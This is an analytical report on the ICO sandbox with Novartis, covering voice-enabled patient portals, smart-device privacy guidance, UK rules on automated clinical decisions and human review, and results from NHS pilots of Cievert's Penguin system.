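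The exit report suggests that people's distrust of smart devices may have come from misunderstanding the technology or receiving unclear information. This is only part of the explanation, because a user who understood that a vendor's staff might listen to recordings could have trusted the vendor less as a result. Better wording helps only if patients would accept the practice it describes. Confusion also persists. In June 2026, the ICO reported that 33% of people were not confident they understood how their smart devices collect, use and share data.

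### The 2026 guidance on smart devices

The ICO released that figure alongside its final guidance on consumer "Internet of Things" products (connected devices such as smart speakers, televisions and fitness trackers). In its 11 June announcement, *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), the ICO told companies that transparency takes more than a privacy notice and that users should get plain explanations at relevant points throughout the product. *Connected products* (James and Gascoigne, 2026) points out that the guidance explains how existing law applies and adds no new requirements.

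On supplier roles, the final guidance goes further than the exit report. According to the ICO's summary of responses to its *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services*, it has new examples of joint controllers, including some that make "converging decisions". The CJEU used the same idea in the Lithuanian case. Two organisations can be joint controllers without deciding anything together, if their separate decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on why and how they use the data. Novartis's choice of fields and the NHS body's choice of patients come close to this. The ICO might therefore find Novartis's position harder to settle today, although the NHS body's clinical purpose would still count in the company's favour.

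The final *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* keeps the draft's headings on timing, different product interfaces and multiple users. According to the draft chapter *How should we tell people what we're doing?*, companies must provide privacy information when they collect the data, and should consider a short "just-in-time" notice when a user turns on a new feature. Such a notice would suit the Novartis portal well, because patients who joined the typed version would have read a notice that did not mention voice and would need a new explanation before they first pressed the microphone button.

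For devices with little or no screen, the draft suggested giving the information aloud or through a companion app, and playing a sound when the device starts to listen. Reading a full web notice aloud would take too long, so the layered approach the ICO recommended to Novartis matters even more for speech. The final version also refers to assistive technologies, which the exit report does not mention.

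Shared households are the hardest case. The draft requires companies to inform everyone whose data the product will use, including people without an account. It suggests separate accounts, or settings that anyone in the home can open. The final text says that obtaining consent from people without accounts "may be difficult", as Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026) noted. Van Mil and Quintais (2022) concluded that, under EU law, people who use a voice assistant will probably be joint controllers with the platform and outside developers when it collects other people's data. A patient who answered a questionnaire in the kitchen could then share legal responsibility for recording a relative's remarks. The relative might also hear the speaker read out questions about the patient's illness. Patients should at least be able to switch to typing, and a portal should not read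 health information aloud unless the patient asks it to.

The guidance would cover only some parts of a voice-enabled portal. It would cover a smart speaker in the patient's home, including the work of the speaker's manufacturer, the cloud provider and the developer of any app that connected the speaker to the portal. It would also cover the patient's phone if the phone set up or controlled the speaker. It probably wouldn't cover a patient speaking to the portal through an ordinary web browser, because the ICO includes phones, tablets and computers only in connection with a smart device. It probably wouldn't cover the clinician's side either, since it excludes devices in "enterprise and industrial settings". A speaker that a hospital lent to a patient is harder to classify, because it would be a consumer product in a home but part of a hospital service. The UK GDPR would apply in all of these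 cases, and the NHS body would still have to inform the patient.

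## How patients' answers lead to clinical decisions

A clinic can use a patient's answers to decide what to do next, such as whether to bring an appointment forward or cancel it. Software can make some of these decisions without a clinician, but data protection law restricts this, so the ICO and Novartis checked the portal's planned uses for any in which software would decide alone.

### The law in 2021

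At the time, Article 22 of the UK GDPR let software alone take a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone in only three cases: if the decision was necessary for a contract, if the law authorised it, or if the person had given explicit consent. For health data and other special category data, Article 22(4) also required either explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation had to explain the process clearly, let the person challenge the decision and provide a human to look at it on request. A request for consent had to explain that the decision would be entirely automated, according to the ICO's *When can we carry out this type of processing?*

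None of this applied if a human played a meaningful part in the decision. The ICO and Novartis had to work out whose involvement would count and how much the law required.

### An appointment cancelled by software

The ICO's exit report gives the example of a patient due for a routine follow-up appointment. The patient answers the portal's questions, the answers show a significant improvement, and the software cancels the appointment.

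Novartis and the regulator discussed whether a patient's answers counted as human intervention. They agreed that the answers did not, and that only a qualified clinician could provide it. The exit report does not explain why, but the reasons are fairly clear. A patient who reports less stiffness is not judging whether it is safe to miss the appointment, and may not know that the answer could cancel it. The patient also cannot overrule the software. If supplying information counted as human intervention, hardly any decision would be solely automated, because people who apply for a loan online also fill in a form.

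They also agreed that the cancellation could have a significant effect. Many patients who feel well would be glad to avoid a trip to hospital, but a clinician at a follow-up appointment may find something the questionnaire does not cover, such as a side effect of the drug that relieved the pain. Another patient's score may have improved only because they answered during a good week. An improved score does not show which patients would be harmed by missing the appointment.

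Clinicians also did not want fully automated decisions, so the ICO and Novartis considered an alternative. The software would detect the same improvement but only alert the clinician, who would then consider whether to cancel. Article 22 would not apply as long as the clinician examined the data and did not decide based on the alert alone.

The patient might not notice any difference between the two versions, since the appointment is cancelled in both. The legal position depends on what the clinician does between reading the alert and cancelling the appointment.

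### Automation bias

People who work with a computer's recommendations tend to start relying on them instead of their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. The ICO warned Novartis that the risk might be greater among busy NHS clinicians. It suggested training clinicians when a hospital introduced the portal, so that they knew about the risk and used the software to support their judgement, not replace it.

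The regulator had already taken this position on other systems. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the regulator's advice that human reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. If they approve it without checking, the decision may legally count as solely automated.

Training is a sensible but weak precaution, because a clinician who knows about automation bias may still have no time to check. An alert that recommends cancelling an appointment is especially tempting to accept, since doing so saves work. The exit report presents training as one possible safeguard and describes no others. A hospital could also have clinicians assess a sample of cases without seeing the alert, and compare their decisions with those made after an alert.

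### The same example under the current rules

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, five years after the exit report, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), and applies only to decisions taken from that date.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person, including their health. The portal would be profiling patients if it inferred from their answers that they had improved.

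The new rules are looser for ordinary personal data, which organisations can now use for significant automated decisions in a wide range of circumstances if they provide safeguards. For health data, Article 22B keeps restrictions much like the old ones. A hospital that wanted software to cancel the appointment would need one of the following:

- the patient's explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision;
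- a contract that made the decision necessary, together with a substantial public interest;
- a law that required or authorised the decision, together with a substantial public interest.

The hospital could rely on patients' consent, but it would have to explain how the software decides and what the decision could lead to, and patients would have to be free to refuse. A contract is an unlikely basis for NHS care. The hospital might instead rely on its general legal powers to run clinics. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), accepts that a general power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. The hospital would find that hard to show when it could send an alert to a clinician instead.

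Even with a valid condition, Article 22C would require the hospital to tell the patient about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A telephone line for restoring cancelled appointments might provide some of these safeguards, but it would not make the cancellation a human decision, because the ICO's draft requires human involvement before the decision is applied to the person.

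Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect. Ministers could use these regulations to decide whether cancelling a routine appointment has a significant effect.

### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March, supports the conclusions that the regulator reached with Novartis. The rules on automated decision-making still apply if a human only enters the data and the software decides. The draft also lists access to medical interventions among the factors for judging whether an effect is significant. Where a decision may be serious for some people and trivial for others, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can reliably tell the two groups apart.

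The draft is more specific than the exit report about the clinician's role. For every patient, the clinician should have the authority to keep the appointment, understand how the software works and where it can go wrong, and consider the data behind the recommendation. Spot checks are not enough. The hospital should also record how the clinician was involved. Setting the software's thresholds in advance does not count as involvement in a decision about a particular patient.

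Software that cancels appointments at a fixed score may be taking a decision, because the symptom score assesses the patient's health. A hospital might argue otherwise, since the draft excludes systems that merely apply a rule set by a human. But the excluded systems include, for example, one that accepts only certain payment cards, which doesn't assess the customer. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) also explains that simple systems can fall under the rules, and its examples include hospital software that sorts patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement.

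The guidance is not final, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is ready. The ICO's list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gave winter 2026 as the publication date, and the contents page of its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November.

Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reported that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in October. Clearer rules might help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful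 human involvement inconsistently.

### Cievert's Penguin system in NHS clinics

Cievert, later renamed Evergreen, very probably built the portal. Its Penguin Patient Management System has a similar name and the same main functions, and Cievert and Novartis planned to start with rheumatology and dermatology, the two specialties discussed in the sandbox.

Besides collecting patients' answers, Penguin was meant to flag patients whose scores fell outside limits that clinicians set or were steadily getting worse. These alerts identify patients who may need more care, which is the opposite of the ICO's example.

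| Pilot | Patients who responded | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Salford, rheumatology | 100 of 191 | Some earlier appointments; ended early |
| Wolverhampton, rheumatology | 232 of 350 | Paused |
| Leeds, rheumatology | Not given; 130 enrolled | 21 telephone and 19 clinic reviews |
| Leeds, dermatology | 18 of 53 | Did not meet expectations |
| Leeds, ophthalmology | 471 of 698 | 15 needed face-to-face appointments |
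| Royal Free, rheumatology | Not given; 1,662 questionnaires completed | No health outcomes |
| Northern Care Alliance, physiotherapy | 1,675 of 2,818 | Some patients discharged from the waiting list |
| Northern Care Alliance, neurology | 10 patients added | Too few to measure outcomes |

All these results come from Novartis, which hoped to benefit from the pilots. Novartis does not report a control group on any of its pages, so the pilots cannot show whether patients did better than they would have with ordinary care. The response rates show that many patients were willing to fill in a questionnaire, but do not measure whether it improved their health. The disappointing results are easier to trust because Novartis had little reason to exaggerate them.

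The Royal Free total is less impressive than it looks because Novartis added up completions of four questionnaires, including repeats by the same patients. Novartis listed 360 patients as having received the questionnaires, but each one had more than 400 completions, so some patients must have filled in the same one more than once. In neurology, staff added only ten patients in a year, and Novartis' *Digital Solution* page on that pilot calls its outcomes "still hypothetical".

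Patients who gave their views were mostly positive. In Wolverhampton, the survey went to 188 patients. 93% found Penguin easy to use, according to Novartis, and 80% believed that the rheumatology team would review their answers.

### Whether clinicians could examine the data

The Leeds ophthalmology team used Penguin to work through a backlog of overdue appointments for people with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The team reviewed 471 responses in 20 hours, compared with an estimated 160 hours by the usual method, according to Novartis' *Digital Solution* page. Only 15 patients needed a face-to-face appointment, and none of them needed urgent treatment.

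Two and a half minutes may be enough to read a short questionnaire and notice a worrying answer. The law sets no minimum time, and the team seems to have reviewed every response, which is better than looking only at patients flagged by the software. But two and a half minutes leaves little time to open a patient's record and compare the answers with earlier results, which matters because diabetic retinopathy often causes no symptoms in its early stages. Novartis does not explain whether the team also looked at eye scans, or what later happened to the 456 patients who were not called in, so it is unclear whether these faster reviews were safe.

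In Salford, clinicians could not see several of a patient's results at the same time because Penguin did not work well with the hospital's IT. Staff did not have time to put together the "full picture", either during follow-up appointments or outside them, according to Novartis' *Digital Solution* page on Salford. The pilot still led to earlier appointments for some patients, but it ended early because the department could not adopt the system as standard practice.

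Other sites had similar trouble. Wolverhampton's staff had to check both Penguin and the NHS systems, and the NHS IT teams had not completed the link the project had requested. In Leeds dermatology, Novartis blamed the lack of a direct link to patient records and the heavy workload, which included more suspected skin cancer referrals after the pandemic. The typed system avoided speech recognition errors, but physiotherapy staff at the Northern Care Alliance had to enter much of the feedback by hand. According to Novartis' *Digital Solution* page on that service, this took time and introduced human error, and the format of the data made it extremely difficult to decide which patients to see first.

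Health Tech Digital's *Novartis UK and Cievert announce digital innovation partnership to support the NHS* reported plans whose first aim was a single platform that would save clinicians from moving between several systems. That aim had not been met at these sites.

These problems undermine the ICO's condition that clinicians examine the data for themselves. Clinicians can do this only if they have the relevant data and enough time to read them, and training cannot provide either. If checking the record takes ten minutes and the clinician has two, they will probably rely on the alert.

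The consequences of accepting a mistaken alert without checking it depend on what the alert recommends. If it recommends seeing a patient sooner, the mistake may lead to an unnecessary appointment, but the clinician will then examine the patient. If it recommends a cancellation, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse. Before using Penguin or a similar system to cancel appointments, a hospital should measure how long clinicians take to open the answers, earlier scores and patient record together, and allow that much time for each decision.

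### Patients without an alert

In the Leeds rheumatology service, patients with stable rheumatoid arthritis filled in questionnaires every three months. Answers past a pre-set limit raised a flag, and staff checked the patient's record before arranging a call or a clinic visit. According to Novartis, the service identified 21 patients for telephone review and 19 for a clinic appointment over a year. The team considered the rest stable and did not follow them up at that point.

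The ICO's example does not cover this arrangement, in which software can affect a patient's care by not raising an alert. Novartis does not say whether a clinician read the answers that raised no flag. If nobody did, the software in effect decided which patients the team would not contact. This may have been less serious than an automatic cancellation. The patients were on a patient-initiated pathway, in which people ask for an appointment when they need one instead of attending at fixed intervals, so they could still contact the clinic. Staff had also presumably chosen them for the pathway. But a patient who relied on the questionnaires to detect a problem might not think to call.

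Patients who do not answer are another risk, because the system has no answers to flag. In Leeds ophthalmology, 227 patients did not respond, and Novartis does not report what happened to them. The rheumatology team was still developing a systematic way to identify patients who had stopped taking part. Its analysis of trends also needed more work, although Novartis had advertised alerts for steadily worsening scores as a main function of the system. A hospital should have a clinician review at least some unflagged answers to test the limits used for flagging, and staff should contact patients who do not reply. A clinician should review every case in which a patient could lose an appointment because no flag was raised.

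### No sign of a voice version

Novartis had told the ICO that it would return to voice technology, but neither the partnership announcement nor any of its pages on these eight pilots, the most recent from February 2025, mentions a voice function. Voice might have helped some patients to answer, but it would not have given clinicians more time to review the answers. A clinician could have asked the portal for a patient's recent results without typing, but at several of these hospitals the software had no working link to the patient record.
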